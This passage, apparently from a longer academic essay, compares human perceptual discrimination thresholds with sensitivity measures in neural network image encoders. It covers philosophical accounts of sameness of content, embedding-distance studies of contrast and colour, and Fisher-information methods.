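A better test would measure how confusion declines as two stimuli become less alike. People almost never confuse two strokes with three, but their confusion between two tilts declines smoothly as the difference grows. This test preserves Beck's verdict on small numbers and gives the expected answer for tilt.

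### Why matching cannot define sameness

The simplest criterion, that two shades have the same perceptual content if the observer can't tell them apart, fails when small differences add up. Suppose that shades A, B and C have hues of 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and that the observer's threshold is 3 degrees. The observer can't tell A from B or B from C, but can tell A from C. By the criterion, A has the same content as B, and B the same as C. Because identity is transitive, A must then have the same content as C, but the observer can see that it doesn't.

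Kistler notes that cases like this seem to refute the existence of appearances. They are also a problem for McDowell, because B falls under both the concept "that shade" formed by looking at A and the one formed by looking at C.

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Nelson Goodman proposed that two shades have the same quality if they match exactly the same shades. Even if A and B match each other, they differ in quality if a third shade matches B but not A. Unlike matching, sameness of quality defined this way is transitive, as identity requires.

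Goodman's repair makes content very fine indeed. Suppose that two shades match whenever their hues differ by less than a threshold t, and that A and B differ by some tiny amount ε. A shade at

hue of A + t + ε/2

is slightly too far from A to match it, but close enough to match B. With a threshold of 3 degrees, a shade at 23.05 degrees separates hues of 20 and 20.1. If every possible shade is available for comparison, then any difference in hue, however small, makes a difference in content. With a limited set of paint chips, the grain depends on which chips are in the set, and adding one chip can split a content in two. Counting any performance above chance as a failure to match leads to much the same result, because with enough trials the observer could distinguish A from B directly.

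Discrimination can also depend on something other than the perception of each stimulus. Two guitar strings played together at slightly different pitches produce beats, a regular pulsing in loudness that can reveal a difference between notes that sound identical when played separately. *Just noticeable differences* uses this example and that of two colour patches whose small difference is visible at their border when they touch, but not when they are slightly apart. Block argues in *How not to clarify phenomenal precision* that, conversely, two experiences may differ in a way the person can't detect, because telling them apart takes thought as well as perception.

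In *Sensory Qualities* (1993) and later in *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark developed an account that uses all of an observer's comparisons together. An experimenter collects judgments about many pairs of stimuli, then arranges points so that the distances between them fit those judgments as closely as possible. In the resulting quality space, each shade's quality is its position relative to the others. A, B and C can occupy three positions in a row, each too close to its neighbour for the observer to distinguish reliably, so the failure of transitivity causes no contradiction. Rosenthal's *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (2025) traces the idea to the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine, and defends it by arguing that many things are best understood through their relations.

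Quality spaces work well for comparing shades within one observer. To compare shades between observers, or between a person and a network, we also have to decide which positions in the two spaces correspond. If the hues formed a perfectly symmetrical circle, we could rotate one observer's circle until its red lined up with the other's green, and all the distances would still agree. The relations between hues would then not be enough to determine which position represents red. We would also need to know which surfaces cause the observer's state at each position.

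### Ranges and capacities

How finely an observer registers differences is separate from how precise each representation is. In *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, Block defines precision as the range of values a representation attributes to something. Representing someone as between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10 is more precise than representing them as between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet. Two wide ranges can still differ slightly. In Block's example, one percept represents an image's contrast as between 4 and 98 percent, and another represents it as between 4.1 and 98.1 percent. Their contents differ, although each barely narrows down the contrast.

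Block's puzzle starts from the fact that people are more sensitive to contrast in some parts of the visual field than in others. When someone looks at a cross, a striped patch with 30 percent contrast above it can look the same as one with 10 percent contrast to the side. If both percepts are accurate, their shared content must cover at least the range from 10 to 30 percent. But when the person looks directly at each patch in turn, they look clearly different. If the character of an experience comes from its content, then content should be more precise in direct view. Block cites evidence that contrast is represented with about the same precision in both cases, and concludes that content does not explain what the experience is like.

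*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* replies that Block has not adequately supported the inference from how things look to how precise the content must be. One could also say that at least one of the peripheral percepts is slightly wrong. Block rejects widespread error on the grounds that perceptual states get their contents from a history of accurate perception, but a mostly accurate history seems compatible with small, regular errors in peripheral vision.

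The distinction between grain and precision applies to networks whatever we decide about experience. An encoder's vector may shift whenever hue changes by a tenth of a degree, even though each vector represents only that the hue is between 10 and 30 degrees. The shift shows that the vehicle is fine-grained, but not how wide a range of hues each vector represents.

Schellenberg, in *Perceptual Capacities*, offers a way to specify content without starting from matches. A perceptual capacity has the function of discriminating and singling out things of a certain kind, and that kind distinguishes it from other capacities. Someone looking at a field of flowers may use capacities for red and yellow, or finer ones for crimson, scarlet and vermilion. Two views of the field could then have the same content at the coarse level but different content at the fine level.

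Schellenberg's account also explains why discrimination is not enough. Seeing a red patch and seeing a blue one may both involve telling red from blue, but only seeing the red patch singles out red. The account can also apply to artificial systems, because Schellenberg holds that functions do not depend on evolutionary history and that a computer can have them. It still faces the problem of thresholds, though. To have a capacity for exactly A's shade, an observer would have to be able to single out A when B is present, and we would again need to say how often the observer must succeed.

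### Setting a threshold for a network

Since a standard encoder has no internal noise, a researcher has to decide what counts as a difference. To see how much the decision matters, suppose that a network represents hue h with two units whose activations are cos h and sin h. The distance between the vectors for two hues is

d = 2|sin((h₁ − h₂)/2)|,

which is about 0.035 for A and B, the same for B and C, and 0.070 for A and C. The distances are exact and the same every time, but they do not say which pairs count as the same.

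A researcher can choose a cut-off and treat vectors closer than that as the same. Another option is to add random noise to each unit and ask how often an ideal observer, who knows the vectors for both hues, could say which of two noisy vectors came from A and which from B. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share of correct answers is

P = Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A third option is to attach a reader, meaning any later process that takes the vector and produces an answer. The results for the three shades vary with the choice.

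| Criterion | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference between vectors | different | different | different |
| Distance of at least 0.02 | different | different | different |
| Distance of at least 0.05 | same | same | different |
| Goodman's test, with matching below 0.05 | different | different | different |
| Noise of 0.025, at least 75 percent correct | different (84%) | different (84%) | different (98%) |
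| Noise of 0.05, at least 75 percent correct | same (69%) | same (69%) | different (84%) |
| Reader that rounds hue to the nearest 5 degrees | same | different | different |
| Reader that asks whether hue exceeds 21 degrees | different | same | different |

A and B count as the same under three of these criteria and different under five, although the network and the images never change. Under a distance cut-off, or under noise with a required success rate, sameness can fail to be transitive, as it does in human judgments. Readers that sort hues into classes avoid this, but they can separate two close hues while grouping two that are further apart. For example, the reader that rounds to the nearest 5 degrees treats 22.4 and 22.6 degrees as different, but 17.6 and 22.4 degrees as the same.

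Another problem with cut-offs and added noise is that the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying a unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would leave every output the same, but it would change distances and the effect of a fixed amount of noise. Two networks that behave identically could therefore have different thresholds. A reader's outputs stay the same if its weights are rescaled to match, as the weights of the network's later layers would be.

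Rounding sets the only threshold in a deterministic network that nobody has to choose. If the computer stores the two activations in bfloat16, hues near 20 degrees that differ by much less than a tenth of a degree will often produce the same pair of numbers, so everything the network computes from those numbers will also be the same. This limit is much finer than the thresholds in the example, and it depends on the number format rather than on what the network has learned.

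A real embedding responds to much besides hue. Moving the paint chip to another part of the picture might change the vector more than replacing A with B. If so, a cut-off based on the whole vector would count the moved chip as having a different content, even if all later processing treats its colour as the same.

### What an account based on use would add

In the examples so far, the researcher chooses the reader. On an account based on use, the system's own use of the vector takes the reader's place. In a human case from Evans, which Kelly discusses, hearing a sound as coming from the left consists partly in being disposed to turn left. If two people side by side are disposed to turn in opposite directions, it makes no sense to say that they hear the sound as coming from the same place. In *Beyond Veridicality*, Jung (2026) also ties content to action, and argues that two accurate percepts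 can differ in content because of the role attention plays in guiding a task.

By this criterion, A and B have the same content in a network if the rest of the system treats their vectors as interchangeable, which the swap described earlier would test. Rescaling activations doesn't affect the criterion, and the answer can vary with the task. A and B may be interchangeable when someone asks a multimodal model whether a chip is red, but not when they ask which of two chips is more orange.

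But outputs also vary by degree. Before a model produces a word, it computes a probability for every word it might produce, and swapping A for B might change the probability of "red" from 0.913 to 0.912. If that counts as a difference in use, so does almost every difference between vectors. If only the chosen word counts, A and B will usually be the same, unless they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between answers. Asking whether they are interchangeable in every possible task raises the same difficulty as Goodman's test, because some comparison could probably be close enough for the tiny difference to change the result.

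Models that choose their words at random according to these probabilities partly avoid this problem. Their answers vary from trial to trial, so a researcher can measure a success rate without adding noise to the activations. Someone still chooses the amount of randomness, but that setting is part of the system that people use.

Sameness of content in a network is therefore relative to a task, a reader and a required success rate. So if a researcher adds noise to an encoder and adjusts the noise level σ until the encoder's threshold for one red equals a person's, the match is not evidence that the two see equally finely. With σ fixed, the researcher can then check whether the encoder's thresholds also match the person's for other reds, and for greens and blues.

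## Thresholds read from distances between embeddings

Researchers can also run this check without adding noise, by measuring distances between embeddings. A researcher gives an encoder a reference image and a series of comparison images that depart from it in small steps, and records the embedding of each. The step at which the distance from the reference embedding reaches a chosen value, the criterion, counts as the encoder's threshold. The researcher can then compare this threshold with people's threshold for the same images.

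Some studies use Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two embeddings. Others use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the embeddings a and b:

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Doubling every number in an embedding leaves its cosine distance from the original at zero, although the Euclidean distance may be large.

Because the researcher chooses the criterion, only comparisons between thresholds are informative. Suppose a one-degree change in hue moves an embedding by 0.004 near a certain red and by 0.002 near a certain green. A criterion of 0.01 gives thresholds of 2.5 degrees for the red and 5 for the green, and a criterion of 0.02 gives 5 and 10. With either criterion, the green's threshold is twice the red's, and researchers can test whether human observers show the same ratio.

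The comparison also assumes that noise in human vision is similar for both colours, since human thresholds depend partly on noise and a distance between embeddings does not.

### Deep features as perceptual metrics

The first studies of this kind used photographs. In *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, Dekel (2017) used 1,080 image patches for which psychophysicists had already measured human thresholds. Each threshold was the amount of random noise people needed to tell a noisy copy from two clean ones 75 percent of the time. Dekel added the same kind of noise to the images and averaged the absolute change in activation over all the units of an image classifier. This average explained about 60 percent of the variation in human thresholds, as much as a detailed model of human vision with dozens of measured parameters. Image contrast alone explained 27 percent, and one person's thresholds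 explained 84 percent of the variation in another's.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments about distorted image patches. In most trials, people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. In a smaller test of just noticeable differences, they saw a patch and a distorted version for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Distances between the activations of trained networks predicted the choices better than the standard formulas for image similarity, whether or not the training used labels. Networks with random weights did much worse, so the agreement doesn't come from the architecture alone.

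The embeddings of more accurate classifiers do not match human perception better. *The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) compared 26 classifiers with human data on 3,000 pairs of photographs. GoogLeNet, which dates from 2015 and is much less accurate than later networks, matched the human data best overall. The similarities between its embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's similarity ratings. No network reached a correlation above 0.24 with the time people took to tell apart two photographs shown in rapid succession. Noise in the response times explains some of this gap, but the result is still a reason not to treat rated similarity and ease of discrimination as the same thing.

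Noise, blur and the other distortions in these studies change many properties of an image at once. So an encoder could predict how visible these distortions are without representing small differences in any single property, such as hue or tilt, nearly as finely as people do.

### Contrast

Contrast is easier to isolate, because a striped patch can fade into a plain grey field while everything else stays the same. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the image encoders of 45 models with nine experiments from vision science. In the simplest, the reference was a uniform grey field and the test image added a Gabor patch, a small area of stripes that fades out at the edges. They measured the angle between the two embeddings on a scale from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. They also modified the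 models to accept finer pixel values than the usual 256 levels, because one step between levels is often larger than a person's detection threshold.

People detect stripes most easily at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, and need more contrast when the stripes are broader or narrower. If an encoder had the same relative sensitivity, the angle between its embeddings of the stripes and the grey field would be the same at the human threshold for every stripe width. None of the models came close to this. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion were, like people, more sensitive to stripes of intermediate width. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and the segmentation model SAM-2 responded inconsistently from one width to the next.

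Cai and colleagues scored the models by taking contrasts from half to twice the human threshold at many stripe widths and computing the rank correlation between these multiples and the angles. A high score requires the angle at threshold to be about the same for every width, so that a single criterion works for all of them. They could not use the angles at threshold directly because some models gave an angle of exactly zero for most images in that range. They interpret a zero as no detected difference, but rounding may be part of the explanation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cosine of any angle below about 0.014 degrees rounds to 1, so two slightly different embeddings can have a computed angle of zero.

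The models did better on masking, in which one pattern makes a similar one harder to see. As the background pattern gains contrast, people need more contrast to detect a Gabor patch on top of it. Thresholds inferred from the angles between DINOv2 and OpenCLIP embeddings rose at roughly the human rate, and some versions of both models matched or beat ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built to model human vision. These two encoders also came closest to matching how people see clearly visible stripes, which seem to have the same contrast whatever their width. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders have more opportunity to learn masking than sensitivity to faint stripes, because photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely show faint stripes on a plain field.

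They tried several distance measures and kept the one that agreed best with the human data. That choice favours agreement with humans, which makes the good results on masking slightly less impressive and the failures on detection more convincing.

### Ellipses in colour space

The physicist David MacAdam showed in 1942 that just noticeable differences in colour form ellipses on the standard chromaticity diagram, and that the ellipses vary in size and direction across the diagram. In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination introduced CIELAB, a colour space meant to make equal distances match equal perceived differences more closely. It has one axis for lightness and two for colour, a* from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. A colour's chroma is its distance from grey.

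CIELAB removed only some of the unevenness, so the commission now uses a correction called CIEDE2000. For two colours of equal lightness, the core of the formula is

ΔE = √[(ΔC / S_C)² + (ΔH / S_H)²],

where ΔC is the difference in chroma, ΔH is the difference in hue expressed as a distance, and the two divisors grow with chroma C. S_C is 1 + 0.045C, and S_H is roughly 1 + 0.015C, with an adjustment for hue. At a chroma of 60, S_C is 3.7 and S_H about 1.9. The colours one unit away from such a reference therefore form an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide, with its long axis pointing towards grey, much like the ellipses that Hong and colleagues measured. A further term tilts the ellipses for blues.

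Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, used CIEDE2000 to test about 50 encoders. They chose 18 reference colours and four levels of chroma (5, 20, 60 and 80) at constant lightness. Around each reference they drew an ellipse containing the colours that people would not distinguish from it, then a disc with a radius twice the ellipse's longer half-axis. They sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 from the rest of the disc, and turned each into a uniform patch that filled the image.

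For each encoder, they computed the cosine distance from the reference patch to each of the 500 samples and took the nearest 250 as the encoder's region. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the number of samples in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The score ranges from 0 for regions with no samples in common to 1 for identical regions.

The best encoder, AIM-v2, had a mean overlap of about 0.22. Ehab and colleagues report that self-supervised encoders generally did better than supervised ones, and that encoders trained with text ranked both highest and lowest. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder did poorly, while VGG16, a convolutional classifier from 2014, did about as well as much larger and newer networks. Overlap was lowest for blues. They conclude that training on large image collections does not by itself produce human-like colour thresholds.

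The ranking by training type compares groups of uneven size. The list of models has 40 supervised encoders, six self-supervised, five trained with text and one autoencoder. The Perception Encoder, one of the most successful, is listed among those trained with text, but the discussion of results describes it as self-supervised. Moving one strong encoder between groups this small could change the ranking. AIM-v2 is also hard to classify because it learns to predict both image patches and text.

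The overlap score measures the shape of each region but not how thresholds vary in size across colour space, which was half of what MacAdam discovered. Because the procedure always takes the nearest 250 samples, it sets a new criterion for each reference colour. An encoder could therefore score 1 throughout while being ten times as sensitive to differences among reds as among greens, a ratio not found in any human observer.

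### Scores below chance

The reported overlaps are also lower than guessing would produce. Suppose that an encoder's distances had nothing to do with colour, so that its 250 nearest samples were a random half of the 500. On average, 125 would fall inside the human region. The two regions would then have 125 samples in common and 375 between them, for an overlap of

125 / 375 ≈ 0.33.

Chance variation around this figure is only about 0.02 for a single reference colour, and much less for an average over many. An overlap of 0.22 means the two regions share about 90 samples, so 160 of the 250 colours nearest to the reference lie outside the human ellipse. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, and even less likely if the encoder's distances increase smoothly with the difference in colour, because the ellipse surrounds the reference. The table gives the overlap for several simple cases,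 with a human ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

| How the nearest 250 samples are chosen | Samples shared with the human region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| By the human ellipse itself | 250 | 1.00 |
| By plain distance in the a*b* plane | 231 | 0.86 |
| By an ellipse of the same shape at right angles to the human one | 206 | 0.70 |
| At random | 125 | 0.33 |
| Highest mean score in the study | about 90 | 0.22 |

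An encoder that included none of the refinements made since 1976 would score 0.86, and one whose ellipses all pointed in the wrong direction would still score 0.70. The study's own maps of distance around each reference show smooth, elongated regions whose direction often partly follows the human ellipses, particularly for DINOv2 and the Perception Encoder. These don't look like maps from encoders that do worse than random.

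So the scores probably do not come from the procedure as Ehab and colleagues describe it. At least two departures from it would give scores this low. If the 500 samples had covered the whole disc evenly, only about 62 would have fallen inside an ellipse of this shape. A perfect encoder would have had all 62 among its 250 nearest samples and scored 62/250, or 0.25, so 0.22 would be close to the maximum. Alternatively, if a program had picked the 250 samples with the lowest similarity instead of the lowest distance, a perfect encoder would have scored 0, and the encoders at the top of the ranking would be the least human-like. These two explanations would support opposite conclusions. Nothing in the paper indicates that either is right, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which, if either, is.

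A smaller problem is that the encoders take sRGB images, and sRGB cannot express some of the most saturated colours, such as a blue-green with a chroma of 60 at medium lightness. Its strongest teal has a chroma of about 30. If the reference colours cover the whole colour circle, some patches must have been replaced by less saturated ones, and different samples may have become identical. This would push overlaps towards chance but could not push them below it.

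*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that networks align with human colour perception only to a limited degree. The mean overlap supports neither that claim nor its opposite. The maps are better evidence, since they show that distances around a colour grow faster in some directions than in others, and that the pattern depends on the colour. Researchers still need to measure how closely that pattern follows human thresholds, ideally with one criterion for all colours and with thresholds taken directly from observers.

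### Overall layout and local thresholds

Other studies compare how people and networks arrange the whole range of colours. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that colour similarities in convolutional networks and vision transformers differ markedly from those people reported in an online survey. Nipun Ravindu Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi later compared 16 networks with human similarity judgments of 93 colours, as Igali and Shamoi (2026) describe in *Beyond Color Geometry*. According to Ehab and colleagues, only the CLIP models matched the human judgments in fine detail.

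Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used two tests. One was representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between all pairs of colours for the network with those for people. With 93 colours, there are 4,278 pairs. A network could score well just by keeping reds, greens and blues apart, since the large distances between groups account for most of the variation.

Their other test, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, is more demanding. It uses no information about which colour each point in the network's space represents, and searches for the pairing with points in the human space that best preserves all the distances. The researcher then counts how many colours are paired with themselves. If a network kept the reds together but arranged them haphazardly, the method would pair many of them with the wrong red. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences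 between the color similarity structures* (2023) had earlier used both tests to compare people with language models such as GPT-4.

Success on the second test is good evidence that a network preserves the order of similar colours. But the colours counted as similar here differ by much more than a discrimination threshold. If people can tell a million colours apart, each of the 93 colours in the set represents, on average, more than 10,000 distinguishable shades, and even the closest pairs are probably easy to tell apart.

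A simple case shows how far overall layout and local thresholds can separate. Suppose that a network places hues around a circle, but puts hue h at the angle

g(h) = h + 4 sin(12h),

with both angles in degrees. No hue is ever more than 4 degrees from its proper place. For hues picked at random, the distances in this network have a correlation of more than 0.99 with the distances on an undistorted circle. Yet the position moves about 11 times as fast at some hues as at others, so a small fixed criterion would give thresholds around ten times as large for some hues as for their neighbours 15 degrees away. Someone who tested only the overall layout would find nearly perfect agreement, while someone who measured thresholds would find a network quite unlike a person with uniform sensitivity to hue.

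Conversely, a network could match every human threshold along a range of hues and still place two very different colours close together. Similarly, rolling a strip of paper into a tube without stretching it brings the two ends together but preserves the distances between nearby points. CLIP's success with the 93 colours is therefore compatible with any result on thresholds, and the two kinds of study do not contradict each other.

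### Stimuli, layers and metrics

These results depend heavily on how the measurement is made. Uniform patches are convenient because they differ only in colour, but encoders rarely see such images in training. Igali and Shamoi presented 330 standard colour chips to 11 vision transformers, once as flat patches and once as shaded spheres. They correlated the distances between embeddings with a human reference derived from a colour-naming survey. For one CLIP model, the correlation rose from 0.40 with patches to 0.56 with spheres. For a large supervised transformer, it fell from 0.51 to 0.46, reversing the two models' ranking. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, scored highest, at about 0.67 with both.

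This ranking differs from that of Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who found CLIP the most human-like. The two studies used different colours and different kinds of human data (naming in one, similarity judgments in the other), so there may be no single correct ranking. The masked autoencoders' success fits the expectation that an encoder which has to restore pixels will keep more detail about colour. However, the models also differ in size and training data, so Igali and Shamoi report an association rather than a cause.

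The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model. In the same study, the language-trained models' agreement with the human reference was high at the input and declined steadily towards the output. Only the masked autoencoders did not lose agreement by the last layer. Dekel found that middle layers predicted noise thresholds best. For the visibility of stripes, the first layer of VGG-19 explained 96 percent of the variation in human data and the last explained 94 percent. When such different layers do about equally well, the test is probably too easy for us to learn much about either. *Alignment and Refinement*, a 2026 conference abstract, avoids picking a layer by comparing responses to patches of different hue at every layer of 21 networks.

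A researcher who studies only the final embedding may therefore miss detail present in earlier layers. But trying every layer and reporting the best one makes chance agreement with people more likely, as does trying several metrics.

The cosine distance between two embeddings can depend heavily on a step that many readers would consider a technicality. Embeddings of similar images often share a large common component, which researchers sometimes subtract before comparing them. If the embeddings of two colours are (10, 1) and (10, −1), they are about 11 degrees apart. Subtracting the shared component (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance between the colours rises from near zero to its maximum.

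Thresholds also depend on how a researcher reads the embedding. People are more sensitive to changes in hue than to changes in chroma, at least for orange colours. *The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract, estimated thresholds for several networks using linear probes instead of distances, and found a similar asymmetry. Unlike a distance, which counts every direction equally, a probe can give weight to the few directions along which colour varies. The result is evidence that the embeddings contain colour information with a human-like pattern of sensitivity, even if that information contributes little to the distances between them.

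### Distances and later processing

The later stages of a network may also be insensitive to much of the distance between two embeddings. Suppose that an embedding has 768 numbers and that the next stage computes ten weighted sums of them. The embedding can then move in at least 758 independent directions without changing any of the sums. Two reds could lie far apart along those directions and be interchangeable for the rest of the system, in which case the account of content based on use would give them the same content. It would give different content to two reds that lie very close together but differ in the direction that determines the answer.

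One remedy is to measure thresholds at the network's output. In *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks*, Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) changed the colour of the light in natural images and measured how much change networks could tolerate when dividing the images into meaningful parts. Around white, the tolerated changes formed an ellipsoid oriented similarly to a MacAdam ellipse. This method avoids both flat patches and arbitrary distances, but it measures tolerance of a colour change, which is different from discrimination. A network that separates a road from the sky under slightly yellow light may encode the yellow and discount it, as people do when they see a white wall as white at sunset.

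In image generators, a later stage clearly does use small differences in colour. Their autoencoders compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the code, from which a decoder rebuilds the image. Santamaria and colleagues added a constant to one channel of the code in the autoencoders of five generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. As the constant grew, the rebuilt image shifted steadily in colour, and its shapes stayed almost the same until the change became large. They used natural images because, they argue, uniform patches show where colours fall in the code but not how the code combines colour with spatial detail. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was among the weak performers in the study by Ehab and colleagues, yet its decoder turns gradual changes in the code into gradual changes in colour. A network can therefore have a fine-grained code for colour that the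 rest of the system uses, even if distances in that code match human thresholds poorly.

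## Local sensitivity and Fisher information

Researchers can measure a network's local sensitivity, the rate at which its response changes with very small changes in the image, instead of the distance between two embeddings. Fisher information combines this rate with the size of the noise in the response. It measures how precisely someone could estimate a stimulus value from the noisy response, so it predicts a discrimination threshold.

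Take a stimulus value s, such as the hue of a paint chip, and a single response r. The Fisher information is

F(s) = E[(∂ log p(r | s) / ∂s)²],

where p(r | s) is the probability of response r to stimulus s, and E is the average over responses. It is large when a small change in s makes a big difference to which responses are likely. If the response is f(s) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the derivative in the brackets is (r − f(s)) f′(s) / σ². The average of (r − f(s))² is σ², so

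F(s) = f′(s)² / σ².

No unbiased estimate of s from one response can have a standard deviation below 1/√F(s), a result known as the Cramér–Rao bound. Discrimination has a similar limit. In a forced choice between two stimuli that differ by a small amount Δs, an ideal observer is right with probability Φ(Δs √F / √2), which reaches 75 percent at

Δs ≈ 0.95 / √F(s).

If the response rises by 2 units per degree of hue and σ is 4, then √F is 0.5 per degree, and no observer who relies on this response can have a threshold below about 1.9 degrees. Doubling the slope or halving the noise would halve this limit. Hong and colleagues left open whether high colour thresholds come from more noise or from a flatter signal. Thresholds alone cannot settle this, because they depend only on the ratio of slope to noise.

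### Two codes behind Weber's law

Weber's law requires √F(s) to be proportional to 1/s. A logarithmic response, f(s) = log s, with constant noise σ meets this requirement because its slope is 1/s, which gives a threshold of 0.95σs. The response f(s) = s has a constant slope of 1, but it also yields Weber's law if the noise grows in proportion to s. With a noise of cs, the threshold is 0.95cs. The table compares the two codes for line length, with a Weber fraction of 0.02.

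| | Logarithmic response, constant noise | Linear response, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average response to 100 mm | 4.61 | 100 |
| Noise at 100 mm | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| Average response to 200 mm | 5.30 | 200 |
| Noise at 200 mm | 0.021 | 4.2 |
| Threshold at 100 mm | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Threshold at 200 mm | 4 mm | 4 mm |

(Growing noise carries a little information of its own, because a wider spread of responses suggests a longer line. Here it lowers the threshold by less than a tenth of a percent.)

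Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024) show in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* that infinitely many codes fit any set of measured thresholds, because any smoothly increasing average response can produce those thresholds if given the right noise.

Both codes in the table are analogue in the mirroring sense, but we can't infer even this from the thresholds. Any one-to-one recoding of r, even into arbitrary code numbers, leaves the Fisher information unchanged, because an ideal observer can undo it. This makes precise the worry that the noise in Beck's argument from Weber's law might arise before the vehicle in question.

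Zhou and colleagues add a constraint from ratings of intensity. They assume that when people rate how bright or loud something is, their average rating is proportional to the average internal response μ(s). In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that such ratings often follow a power law,

μ(s) ∝ s^α,

with α around 0.33 for the brightness of a small light and 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. Doubling the intensity thus raises the rating by about a quarter for the light and elevenfold for the shock. The slope of this function is αs^(α−1). For Weber's law to hold as well, the noise has to be proportional to s times the slope, and therefore to s^α, which is the average response itself. So if the assumption about ratings is right, the logarithmic code with constant noise is wrong wherever ratings follow a power law.

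They tested a more general version on sweetness, saltiness, the loudness of noise and of tones, and visual contrast. For each, they fitted a curve to published thresholds, combined it with a model of noise based on recordings from neurons, and derived the ratings people should give. The derived curves matched the real ratings well, but each had up to three parameters adjusted to fit them, so the test was not very demanding. The assumption that ratings reveal the average response is also controversial, since people may differ in how they turn a sensation into a number. Some independent support comes from an older finding that the spread of loudness ratings grows in proportion to their average, as this account predicts.

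Researchers can record a neural network's f(s) directly, so they don't need ratings to find its shape, but a standard encoder has no noise.

### The most and least noticeable distortions

An image is a list of pixel values x, and a layer's response f(x) is a list of activations. The Jacobian J is the table of all the slopes, with one entry for the effect of each pixel on each activation. If every activation has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the Fisher information becomes a matrix,

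F = JᵀJ / σ²,

and the predicted threshold for adding a distortion in direction u is proportional to 1/√(uᵀFu).

Suppose a model takes an image with two pixels and has two units. One computes 2(x₁ − x₂), the contrast between the pixels, and the other computes 0.1(x₁ + x₂), which depends on their overall brightness. Making one pixel lighter and the other darker by the same amount changes the model's response 20 times as much as lightening both by that amount. These two changes lie along the eigenvectors of F, which are the directions of greatest and least sensitivity. The model therefore predicts that the brightness change must be 20 times as large as the contrast change for people to notice it.

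Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested such predictions on people. The Fisher information matrix for a real photograph is too large to store, but they could compute its product with any distortion. They repeatedly multiplied random noise by the matrix, which turns the noise into the distortion predicted to be most noticeable. A variant finds the one predicted to be least noticeable.

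They did this for six photographs and six layers of VGG16. On each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted copy for a second each and chose the more distorted one. Ten observers completed 120 trials for each distortion, and the threshold was the strength at which they were right 75 percent of the time. A layer's score was the average logarithm of the ratio between people's thresholds for the distortions it was least and most sensitive to. A high score means that people easily see the distortions the layer is most sensitive to and hardly see the ones it is least sensitive to.

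Early layers scored better than later ones. In the deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable became easier for people to see, but so did those predicted to be least noticeable. A network that classifies photographs can discard detail that people still see. This is partly because a layer with fewer activations than the image has pixels must be completely insensitive to some small changes.

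In a second experiment with 19 observers, Berardino and colleagues compared networks fitted to human ratings of distorted photographs. On new images, the predictions of a generic convolutional network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, compared with 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of the early visual system. But the small model did much better on the distortion test. It divides each response by the activity around it, as neurons early in the visual pathway do. A network can therefore predict human ratings of ordinary distortions well and still mispredict how noticeable people find the distortions to which it is most and least sensitive.

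### Newer encoders

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, searched for the pair of image distortions for which relative sensitivity differs most across a set of networks. They found that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, was relatively more sensitive to changes in textured parts of a photograph, and ResNet50, from 2015, to changes in smooth parts. The difference was consistent across 100 photographs, and training the networks on images with altered textures did not remove it. Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist tiny changes designed to cause errors, had a much larger effect on local sensitivity. The researchers also applied the method to a vision transformer, but did not measure human thresholds for any of the distortions.

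Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compared a small version of DINOv2 with human ratings of distorted photographs. Distances between early features had a rank correlation of 0.784 with the ratings, compared with 0.742 for distances at the output. They then used the Jacobian to select the 64 of 384 directions in the early features that most influence the output. Distances along these directions had a correlation of 0.850. As in VGG16, early features matched human judgements better than late ones when every direction counted equally, but the output's sensitivity helped identify the early detail that matters to people.

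One photograph shows why this works. Heavy JPEG compression and coloured noise changed its pixels by nearly the same amount, yet people rated the compressed version as far worse. The noise changed the early features a lot, but mostly in directions that have little effect on the output. Only 6.4 percent of the squared movement caused by noise lay along the 64 chosen directions, compared with 14.3 percent for compression.

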